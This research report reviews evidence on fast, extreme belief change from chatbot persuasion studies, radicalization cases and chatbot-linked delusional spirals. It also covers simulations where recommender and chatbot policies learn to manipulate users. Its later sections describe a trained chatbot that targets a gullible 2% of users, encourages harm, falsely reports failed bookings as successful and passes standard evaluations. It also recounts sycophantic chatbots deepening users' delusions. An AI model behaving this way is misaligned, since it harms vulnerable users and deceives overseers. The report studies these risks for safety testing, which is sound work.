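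The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effect, at 11.8 points. A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. The simulated moderate in the tester's example jumped from 50 to 95, almost four times as far as the most persuasive model moved the average person.

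Hackenburg and colleagues also built a chatbot that chose its replies for persuasiveness, which is close to what a tester fears. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the average opinion change by 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. These gains are modest, but the system had only one short conversation with each person. A policy that could learn over weeks how a particular person responds might do better.

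Tailoring arguments to the individual never increased persuasion by more than 1 point, even when the models had data on people's initial opinions, ages and party loyalties. Prompting the models to provide facts and evidence worked better, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A second group of experiments concerns beliefs people already hold strongly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand developed the method, which *Just the Facts* (2026) describes and extends. Participants name a conspiracy theory they believe and explain their evidence. An AI system summarizes the theory in a statement, and participants rate how strongly they believe it. A chatbot then argues against their evidence, and they rate the statement again. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that belief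 fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials.

That is a large effect for a single conversation, though the rating may exaggerate it because the statement people rate often includes their own evidence. Someone who rates "The moon landing was faked, because the flag moves in the video" might concede the point about the flag and lower their rating, but still believe the landing was faked. To check for this, *Just the Facts* adds one version in which people rate a more general statement and another in which they rate their belief before explaining their evidence.

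*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts, so the chatbot averages reflect more than any competent person could achieve by text.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most participants in chatbot experiments are paid to discuss a topic they might never have raised. Velez and colleagues studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom chatbot for four weeks, then assigned each to one of three groups for another eight weeks, in August and September 2026.

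In the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the confidence interval just reached zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who would support a payment of $1,500 a month or, in the groups argued the other way, decline to support it. Hidden persuasion changed that share by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21.

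The hidden arguments often had no chance to work because basic income never came up. This was true for 40% of the first group, even though the team added economic news and suggested topics partway through to make the subject more likely to arise.

That accounts for only part of the gap. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, roughly a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is also presumably weaker than a sustained argument. In addition, the team measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If it faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did in Hackenburg's experiment, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left after a month.

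Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk from chatbots in everyday use. Their conclusion is convincing for a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion. Their instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session, and their software removed some closing paragraphs in which the argument seemed forced. A policy rewarded for shifting beliefs might not be so restrained, and some users talk about politics with a chatbot every day.

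### What an average shift can hide

| Experiment | Exposure | Average effect | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* | About 23 minutes of slanted instead of balanced recommendations | Mostly undetectable, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | None found by age, education, political interest or YouTube use |
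| Piccardi and colleagues | Seven days with fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder, out of 100 | No significant differences between planned groups |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | Republicans and independents apparently account for the effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Three months with about a third less like-minded content | None detected | None of 272 subgroup estimates was significant |
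| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation of about nine minutes | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for leading models | Personalization added less than 1 point |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.057 for people who had opposed basic income, 0.022 for supporters |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.22 for people who had opposed basic income, 0.42 for supporters |

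All of these effects are averages, and very different changes can produce the same average. Take 50 people who rate a belief from 0 to 100:

- If all 50 move 2 points, they move 100 points in total, which is an average of 2.
- If 49 stay where they are and one goes from 0 to 100, they also move 100 points in total, and the average is again 2.

In the first case, hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves. In the second, one person has completely reversed a belief. The average would also be 2 points if half the group moved 10 points in one direction and the other half moved 6 points in the opposite direction.

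The average shift limits how common drastic shifts can be. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, an average of 2 points means that at most 4% of people moved 50 points or more, because 4% of 50 is 2. For an average of 10 points, the limit is 20%. If some people moved the other way, the share could exceed these limits.

Shares of people who gave a certain answer are also easy to misread. The 21-point change after the open conversation about basic income could have come from small shifts rather than from converting one person in five, because someone who went from "neutral" to mild support counts fully toward it. The average person moved only half a step on the five-point scale.

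To tell the two cases apart, researchers need each person's answers from before and after the experiment, in both the control and treated groups. People's answers vary from one survey to the next even without treatment. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 10 points in the control group. If everyone in the treated group moved an extra 2 points, that group's standard deviation would still be 10. If one in 50 moved an extra 100 points, it would be about 17, and the treated group would contain a cluster of huge jumps absent from the control group.

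Researchers still couldn't be sure how much the treatment changed any one person's beliefs, because they never see how that person would have answered without it. Extra surveys before and after the treatment would help. Repeating the experiment with other topics would show whether the same people move far each time, as expected if they are generally susceptible.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is unusual in reporting the spread of individual shifts. Participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions it had a hidden incentive to steer them. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, regardless of direction, with a standard deviation of 22.4. A repeat with another model and 115 people gave nearly the same figures, 15.8 and 21.0. A standard deviation larger than the average suggests that the shifts were very uneven. The original study's figures would be almost the same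 if a third of the participants had moved 47 points and the rest had not moved at all.

However, the chatbot did not cause all of those shifts. A person who answered 60 before the conversation and 50 after it adds 10 points to the total, even if they were just answering inconsistently, as people ordinarily do. The figures also include conversations without any manipulation. They still show that a simulated population in which everyone moves by the average amount would be unrealistic.

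Comparing subgroups can reveal susceptible users only if they share a trait that researchers recorded. Nyhan and colleagues' 272 estimates are good evidence that, for example, strong partisans did not react very differently from other people. But if one person in 1,000 were highly susceptible for some unrecorded reason, the treated half of their sample would have included only about 12 such people, too few to change the average noticeably.

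Experimenters also avoid the conditions most likely to produce drastic change. The team that imitated YouTube excluded videos on white nationalism, support for ISIS and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons. Nyhan and colleagues, also for ethical reasons, reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and planned to stop early if measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected. Nobody could ethically reproduce the long chatbot conversations that have reportedly harmed some users. The small average effects in these experiments therefore come from fairly mild material and are little guide to the largest shift a person can undergo.

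## Case records of fast and extreme belief change

Most records of drastic belief change come from journalists, courts and public inquiries that reconstruct one person's history afterward. They include the extreme material that experiments leave out and often span years of exposure instead of minutes. But nobody measured these people's beliefs as they changed, so the timelines depend on memories, logs and police files of uneven quality.

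### Caleb Cain

Cain said in a YouTube video that he "fell down the alt-right rabbit hole." To back up his recollections, he gave The New York Times his YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. He had dropped out of community college after three semesters and was broke and depressed when he went to YouTube for help. In late 2014, the site recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, the Canadian commentator whom one audit labeled Alt-lite and another White Identitarian. Cain was then a liberal who worried about inequality and climate change.

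Over the next two years he moved on to other right-wing creators. He took a job packing boxes in a warehouse, where he watched videos and listened to podcasts all day, and he fell asleep to YouTube at night. In 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than twice as many as in 2015. The article describes his transformation as complete by election night in November 2016, about two years after the first Molyneux video. He began exploring openly white nationalist channels only after that.

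YouTube also played a part in Cain's exit. In 2018 it began recommending left-wing creators who copied the combative style of right-wing videos. He first dismissed them as propaganda, then kept watching and started to wonder whether they had a point. By 2019 he had renounced the movement.

This record is unusually good, but it is weakest at the beginning. The log goes back only to 2015, so the account of the late 2014 recommendation that supposedly started Cain's radicalization seems to rest on his memory. The log also lists his videos and searches without showing which videos he found through recommendations.

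Cain mostly blamed the creators, whom he called a "decentralized cult." Roose, the reporter, pointed to Cain's alienation, the persuasive creators and YouTube's product decisions, and concluded that YouTube "may have played a role," which seems about right. The case also shows how much exposure such a change can involve. Nearly 4,000 videos a year is about 11 a day, while most participants in the imitation-YouTube experiments watched at most five.

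### The Christchurch attacker

On March 15, 2019, an Australian white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The country's Royal Commission of Inquiry traced his views to childhood. He expressed racist ideas at school and told the Commission that he began to think politically at about 12. He told his mother that he had used 4chan, an anonymous message board, since he was 14.

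Much else was going on in his life. His mother's partner assaulted her and the children. His father fell ill with cancer and killed himself in 2010, leaving his son with about 457,000 Australian dollars in gifts, inheritance and compensation. The son stopped working in 2012 and used the money to travel.

The Royal Commission of Inquiry concluded that the attack resulted from a combination of his personality, his money, his political views and an isolated way of life in which few people could temper those views. It found that he had visited far-right forums and spent much time watching similar material on YouTube, and it considered it plausible that exposure to such content "may have contributed" to the attack. In that passage, the Commission did not discuss how he found the content. Lawfare reported that after the Commission published its findings, extremism researchers and journalists criticized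 YouTube for, among other things, its algorithm.

The Commission also accepted the attacker's claim that YouTube had been a far more important source for him than far-right websites. Researchers at the University of Auckland doubted this and searched 4chan for his posts. The Conversation's *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out* describes their method. The board they searched shows the time and location of each anonymous post, so they could compare posts with his known travels. They also looked for personal details and for grammatical errors he made elsewhere. They excluded posts that matched on only one or two of these points.

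By 2015, the posts that researchers attribute to the Christchurch attacker were already calling for mass violence. In 2018, a year before the attack, he wrote about mosques in Christchurch and other towns and said he had a plan. The researchers eventually found 400 posts written over five years, according to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), which announces a book about the work by two of them. Chris Wilson, who co-wrote the book, said the posts show the attacker becoming steadily more radical as his targets changed.

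The identification is an inference, but a fairly strong one because it combines several kinds of evidence. It matters for the rabbit-hole claim because 4chan, unlike YouTube, doesn't choose content for each visitor. If the forum was crucial, as the researchers believe, a personalized recommender probably mattered less than the attacker said. Still, the posts show only that he used 4chan more than he admitted, not that he watched less YouTube.

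The length of the Christchurch gunman's radicalization depends on the starting point. The attack came about 16 years after his first political thoughts in 2002, when he was about 12, and roughly four years after the first known calls for violence. It came 13 months after February 2018, when he wrote the first planning document that the Commission found. RNZ's *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12* (2020) calls the process gradual, which fits the first two counts better than the third.

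### A teenager in Sydney and an attacker in Villach

Belief change was much faster in two recent court cases. On November 9, 2026, the Supreme Court of New South Wales sentenced a 16-year-old who had pleaded guilty over a terrorist plot in Sydney in 2024, when he was 14. Vision of Humanity's *Youth Terror Warning* (2026), an article from the think tank Institute for Economics & Peace, summarizes what the court heard. The boy had become interested in historical conquests and first came across extremist material on TikTok. The app showed him more and more violent content, including material from Islamic State. He then sought approval from others on the messaging app Telegram, researched the finish line of the Sydney Marathon as a target, and searched for bomb-making instructions.

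The defendant's radicalization took about five and a half weeks. The judge said the defendant had been "a normal young teenager", and he received a three-year community-based order instead of a jail term.

Of the four extremist cases, this one most clearly suggests that a recommender played a role, since TikTok chooses most of what its users see and the content reportedly became more violent. It resembles a radicalization pathway in the strict sense. But the summary doesn't include what he searched for or liked, and the people on Telegram may have influenced him as much as the videos did.

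In the second case, a Syrian refugee killed a 14-year-old boy and wounded five other people in a knife attack in Villach, Austria, on February 15, 2025. A court sentenced the attacker to life in prison in May 2026. The prosecution told the jury that he had undergone "lightning radicalisation" on TikTok, which surprised even his brother (Murphy, 2026, *Austrian court sentences Syrian to life in prison for deadly knife attack*).

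Reuters had reported a specific figure much earlier, in *Austrian knife attack suspect was radicalised on TikTok, officials say*, where a spokesman for the prosecutors said that the man had radicalized himself "within three months." He said this on the Monday after the attack, two days into the investigation. A later news report on the website of the Institut kurde, a Kurdish institute in Paris, says that the man radicalized rapidly from 2024 onward by watching TikTok videos and pledged allegiance to Islamic State two days before the attack. If he began in 2024, the process could have taken anywhere from six weeks to more than a year.

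The brother's surprise is also weak evidence that the change was fast. It shows that the family noticed late, and people who watch extremist videos alone on a phone can hide a slow change as easily as a fast one.

### Delusional spirals

Some of the fastest reported belief changes are delusional spirals, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave a person highly confident in an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known cases, then presents a mathematical model of how such spirals could arise.

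Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to get out. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and broke off contact with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

The usual explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users often rate agreeable answers highly. If a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with more confidence and gets more support. Senator Amy Klobuchar told a hearing in October 2025 that users can "start going down a rabbit hole" in this way.

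Chat transcripts are better evidence than a list of watched videos because they contain both sides of the exchange in order, so an investigator can check who first raised an idea and how the chatbot answered. The transcripts show that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. A warning that chatbots are sycophantic may therefore not be enough to stop a spiral once it has begun.

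Transcripts still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Torres "increased" his ketamine use, which implies that he was already taking the drug, and ketamine can make people feel detached from reality. The chatbot may have caused his beliefs, strengthened beliefs the drug had helped produce, or both. People with no history of mental illness can also have a first episode.

The Human Line Project, a group that collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote. They also report that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. These are counts, and the rate depends on how many people use chatbots and what share of cases are reported. If 500 million people used chatbots, 300 cases would be 0.6 per million users, or 60 per million if only one case in 100 had reached the project. Publicity also affects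 the number of reports, because someone who reads about Torres may recognize the same thing in a relative and contact the project.

### Measured durations and impressions

The reported length of each change depends heavily on when the clock starts and stops:

| Case | Reported length | Start and end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caleb Cain | About two years | First recommended Molyneux video to election night 2016 | Cain's memory, plus a log from 2015 onward |
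| Christchurch attacker | 13 months, four years or 16 years | First planning document, first known call for violence or first political thoughts, to the attack | Documents, attributed posts and his own account |
| Sydney teenager | About five and a half weeks | Apparently from first extremist videos, with no clear end | Evidence in court |
| Villach attacker | Three months | Not stated | A prosecutors' spokesman, two days after the attack |
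| Eugene Torres | Weeks | First conversations to belief in a false universe | News reports that drew on his chat transcripts |

The two cases would look less different if the Sydney court had measured the boy's radicalization from when he became interested in conquests, or if the Christchurch inquiry had measured the attacker's from the planning document. They would still differ, because the Christchurch attacker's racism goes back to his school years, while the Sydney judge saw nothing unusual in the boy before 2024.

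An average over many cases could be more informative than any single case. According to Vision of Humanity, the yearly Global Terrorism Index reports that the typical radicalization timeline fell from about 16 months in 2002 to a few months now. The Index links the change to algorithmic amplification on services such as TikTok, Instagram, Discord and Roblox.

Radicalization may well be getting faster, but recommenders are only one possible reason for the shorter recorded times. If records measure radicalization only up to arrest, better detection would shorten the average even if people changed their minds no faster than before. For example, a man who would have carried out an attack after 12 months of watching propaganda, but is arrested after three, would be recorded as having radicalized in three months. The people in the files are also younger. Minors now make up 40% of active joint counterterrorism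 cases in Australia, and a 14-year-old is very unlikely to have spent ten years becoming an extremist.

The Australian Federal Police also studied 55 cases involving people aged 12 to 17 and found that all of them had radicalized wholly or partly online. The same research found that a young user can encounter violent extremist material within 23 minutes. That figure measures time to exposure, not how long a belief takes to change or whether it changes at all.

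Other statements about speed are impressions. Thomas Morgan, the institute's chief research officer, spoke of young people who radicalize "in months rather than years." *San Diego as a Warning* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, argues that violent movements draw in minors "earlier, faster, and often online." It supports "earlier" with cases of boys as young as 12 or 13, but its main example gives little support for "faster." Two teenagers killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, more than a year after law enforcement had received a warning about one of them.

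These experts see files that outsiders don't, so their impressions deserve some weight. But they mostly see people who became dangerous, and a five-week case is more memorable than a slow one, so they may overestimate how common fast change is.

### Possible does not mean common

The Sydney record is good evidence that a 14-year-old can go from an interest in history to planning an attack within weeks. Torres's record is good evidence that someone with no known mental illness can lose touch with reality about as quickly. Several cases also show how the change happened: the person was isolated, the exposure was heavy, and a community or a chatbot gave approval at the right moment. An experiment with a 23-minute session and a survey would miss most of this.

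Case records are poor evidence of what causes radicalization because investigators choose cases by how they ended, a problem statisticians call selection on the outcome. The files include people who became extremists but leave out those who watched the same videos and lost interest.

The trouble is easiest to see with a platform that almost everyone uses. In 2019, according to The New York Times, 94% of Americans aged 18 to 24 used YouTube. Imagine a million young people, of whom 940,000 use YouTube and 60,000 don't, and suppose 100 of the million become extremists:

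- If 94 of the 100 used YouTube, the rate is 100 per million among both users and nonusers. YouTube use makes no difference.
- If 99 of the 100 used YouTube, the rate is about 105 per million among users and 17 per million among nonusers. Users are about six times as likely to become extremists.

In both situations, an investigator who reads only the 100 files will report that nearly all the extremists used YouTube. Even the sixfold difference wouldn't prove that YouTube caused their extremism, because young people who avoid YouTube probably differ from users in other ways.

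The finding that all 55 Australian minors radicalized at least partly online has the same weakness, because nearly all teenagers are online. So does a finding in The New York Times article from the investigative site Bellingcat, which analyzed messages from far-right chat rooms and found that members named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. YouTube is the most popular video site in the world, so it would probably rank high on such a list even if it were no more persuasive than its rivals.

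Vision of Humanity argues that the risk of radicalization starts at home and at school as much as on the platforms, and cites an estimate that 87% of radicalized minors had a history of neglect or psychological abuse. That is presumably far above the rate for all minors, so the association is probably real. But very few neglected children plan terrorist attacks, and we can't tell from the figure how much a recommender contributed for those who did.

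Large databases reduce some of these problems but still lack a comparison group. PIRUS, which compiles public information on people who radicalized in the United States, lets researchers compare extremists with each other. To learn what a recommender contributes, they would also need data on people with similar lives and feeds who never became extremists.

Memory adds a second source of error. People explain their past through their current beliefs, and Cain gave his account after he had turned against the movement. A convert who was still happy with the far right might have described the same two years as a search for the truth. Some people also have reasons to mislead. The Christchurch attacker told the Commission that YouTube mattered more to him than extremist sites, but the 4chan posts suggest that he was hiding how much he used those sites. A story about a normal boy whom an app changed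 within weeks is likely to help a defendant at sentencing, though it may still be true, as the judge in Sydney apparently believed.

### How many people a small study can miss

Suppose a study follows n people and none of them changes drastically. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that a random sample of n people contains no such person is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. With 300 people and no cases, for example, the rate could be as high as about 1%.

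The browser-extension panel of Chen and colleagues had 1,181 participants. If the team had surveyed their beliefs again at the end and found no drastic change, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such change would have been 3/1,181, or about 0.25%. YouTube had two billion monthly users in 2019, so that result would still have been consistent with up to about five million people changing as much as Cain did.

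Five million is an upper bound, and a true number of a few hundred would fit the same result. For YouTube, documented cases put the number of people at a handful or more, and finding no cases in a panel of this size would put it at several million or fewer, which still leaves a wide range.

The calculation also assumes that the participants were a random sample of the population, but they were volunteers, and highly resentful people had been especially reluctant to join. If susceptible people were only a tenth as likely as everyone else to take part, the bound would be about ten times higher, at 2.5%, or 50 million users. Participants also typically stayed for 133 days, which would be long enough to observe all of a change like the Sydney teenager's but not all of one like Cain's.

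The upper limit on the rate of fast, extreme belief change falls slowly as the sample grows. Lowering it to one in 100,000 would take a sample of 300,000 people with no cases. The Nielsen panel was about that large, but it did not record people's beliefs.

At that size, careless answers become a serious problem. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a survey of 300,000 people would contain about three real cases. If one participant in 1,000 clicked the wrong end of a scale in the second survey, there would also be about 300 false ones. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compile case records by going back to those 300 or so people, asking what had happened and checking their logs.

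## Simulations that test AI policies for manipulation incentives

Drastic belief change may be too rare for most studies of real people to detect. In a simulation, a tester can create as many susceptible users as the test needs and see whether a policy learns to exploit them. But the result may depend on how the tester programs these users' beliefs to change.

Most such simulations have four parts:

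1. A simulated user has a hidden belief or preference, which the policy can't read directly.
2. A rule sets how each item or message changes that belief.
3. The user responds, for instance with a click or a rating, and the response becomes the policy's reward.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many sessions so that it collects more reward.

To find out whether a trained policy uses its power to change people, a tester can compare it with a policy trained the same way on users who never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) base a definition on this comparison in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences. This definition is broad enough to include a music service that introduces a beginner to jazz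 one easy album at a time.

### How the rules change a user

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on posts from each source. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two kinds.

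In the simulation, users become more polarized when they see posts from the other side. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked but which strengthened their preference for left-wing ones. It then showed them left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already preferred. The recommender followed the same pattern with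 four types of user that were not in its training.

To support their polarization rule, which they call greatly simplified, Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing many opposing views on social media can increase polarization. This finding supports the direction of the effect but not its size in the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans also capped every click probability at 0.75, a limit they describe as arbitrary, because they thought it unrealistic for a user to click on every post from one side.

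The size matters a great deal. Take the strong-left user and a recommender that already knows the user's leaning. Thirty left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Now suppose the recommender shows seven right-wing posts first:

- If each one multiplies the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, seven of them raise it from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The session earns 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks.
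- If the factor is 1.01, the chance rises only to 0.43, and the session earns about 10.6 clicks.

Polarizing this user gains clicks in the first case and loses them in the second. If seven right-wing posts come first, the break-even factor is about 1.03. A tester without data on that factor therefore can't tell whether the incentive to polarize exists outside the simulation.

The experiment shows that a policy can learn to manipulate users even when manipulation earns little extra reward. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards, though it also polarized some users by accident. Repeated training runs still kept producing the manipulative strategy.

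In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that followed an earlier version of this work, Sparr (2022) rewarded some recommenders for shifting users' beliefs. The thesis therefore tests deliberate manipulation rather than an incentive that arises by accident. Sparr writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or that it is possible with current methods.

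Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a more general rule. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, p and q. The user's liking for the item is p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the preference arrow turns to point in the direction of

p + η(p · q)q

Users therefore move toward items they like and away from items they dislike, at a rate set by the step size η. If a recommender keeps showing one item that the user likes only slightly (0.2), the user's liking passes 0.9 after 25 showings with η = 0.1 and after 233 with η = 0.01. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurement of η for real people. In one version of the model, η shrinks over time, so users become harder to influence.

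This rule allows a rabbit hole, because a recommender could lead a user in two steps to an item that would have repelled them at the start. An item 120 degrees from the user's preference repels them, but an item halfway there, at 60 degrees, attracts them. Once their preference has moved to the halfway item, the first item is only 60 degrees away and attracts them too.

Under this rule, a recommender can earn nearly all the available reward by repeating almost any item the user mildly likes. Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, keeping preferences close to where they began, and show that a suitable mix of items can roughly achieve it if the catalog is varied enough.

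### Comparing a policy with natural change

A tester could also try to learn the rule from data. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and three colleagues trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. Researchers can then use it to simulate how those preferences would change under an unreleased policy.

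People's tastes also change without any help from a recommender, so the team needed a baseline. They define "natural" shifts as the changes that would occur if the recommender showed items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. Natural shifts and the user's original preferences both count as "safe shifts". The area around them is a trust region, meaning a zone in which the team expects little harm. For each item the user chooses, the distance from a safe shift is

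value to the user as the policy has changed them − value to the same user after a safe shift

Suppose someone who has spent a month with a new feed picks a video they value at 0.9. If they would have valued it at 0.2 after a month of random videos, that choice adds 0.7 to the distance. If they would have valued it at 0.9 after the random videos too, it adds nothing, however extreme the video is.

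In the team's simulation, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next choice. It did so by driving users toward one small region of preferences. Judged by users' original preferences, its choices scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the other recommender. When the team added a penalty for leaving the trust region, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by original preferences rose to 6.21.

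The learned model of users was less accurate for a manipulative recommender, the case where a tester most needs accuracy. The team trained two recommenders on the model and scored them on the sum of engagement and the two safe-shift measures. The model's estimate for the penalized recommender was close to the true score (15.15 estimated, 15.52 true), but its estimate for the manipulative one was far too favorable (7.17 estimated, 3.36 true). This is probably because manipulation takes users into states that the training records seldom cover. A model learned from ordinary data would probably also miss a rare susceptible user whom no earlier policy had affected.

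The evidence for the size of the shifts is again weak. The team used records from simulated users because it needed to know their true preferences to check its estimates. Those users followed a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The team also made users more predictable when they held some preferences than when they held others, which gave the recommender a reason to shift their preferences. It acknowledges choosing a set-up in which a learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can detect and restrain manipulation, but not that real recommenders manipulate.

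The trust region limits the policy but lets the simulated user change. If a message can move someone from 50 to 95, the simulation still shows the shift, and the policy loses reward for sending the message. A cap on the user's beliefs would hide that shift. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a new interest in astronomy. The team accepts this drawback because any list of safe shifts would probably be incomplete.

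### A chatbot that singles out 2% of users

The best-known test with language models comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the approval of simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, users describe a temptation such as gambling or drug use.
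- In booking chats, the chatbot tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails.
- In advice chats, users ask whether to try something risky.
- In political chats, users ask about a contested subject and reveal their own opinion.

Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down.

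When every user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. Its replies encouraged gambling and theft, reported failed bookings as successful, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly after training.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone in a therapy-like chat would reward harmful encouragement, so they mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, who correspond to susceptible users here, had descriptions that implied they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded it. The others had descriptions that implied independence and did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while treating the other 98% properly.

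The selection step may help explain how so few users could have such an effect. As published, the algorithm ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as good examples. If harmful replies to the 2% of users earned the highest ratings, they could make up as much as 32% of those examples.

The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when the word "gullible" didn't identify them, in variations where half of the users were gameable. In one variation, the only clue to a user's group was whether they liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use the color. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. In that variation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

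Targeting also made the behavior harder to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it began to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users plausibly resemble "certain minorities" of real ones, and that a small minority is enough for manipulation to emerge. People like replies that validate them, often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. The researchers wanted to show that manipulation can occur, not how often it does.

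They also list unrealistic features of their simulations. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice chats a user who takes the risk has a good experience and then rates the chatbot more highly. They ran no experiment with real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. As partial support, they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which similar training taught models to mislead human evaluators on lower-stakes tasks.

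The defense works for the claim that a policy can learn to target a minority. But the experiment is little help in deciding how far a simulated user's beliefs should move, because nobody's beliefs have to change in the therapy-like chats. The user arrives wanting to gamble, the chatbot agrees in a single reply, and the user approves. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" is a better term for deeper, more lasting changes. A tester could therefore set a strict limit on belief change and still find the targeting they found. The advice chats come closer to belief change, since the chatbot learned to make hesitant users more likely to take the risk.

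### When targeting a few users pays

Whether a manipulation incentive exists depends on a few quantities. Suppose a share p of users is susceptible. Exploiting one of them earns the policy an extra reward g. Trying the same thing on anyone else costs it l, because that person gives a bad rating or leaves. If the policy treats everyone alike, the exploit pays only if

pg > (1 − p)l

A policy that can tell users apart has an easier condition to meet. Let t be its hit rate, the share of susceptible users it correctly picks out. Let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of other users it wrongly treats as susceptible. Targeting then pays if

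ptg > (1 − p)fl

The table works through some cases with g = 1 and l = 0.1. These two values are only illustrations.

| Case | p | t | f | Gain per user | Loss per user | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exploit for everyone | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.098 | No |
| Accurate targeting | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0049 | Yes |
| Rates with identical openings from Williams and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.01 | Yes |
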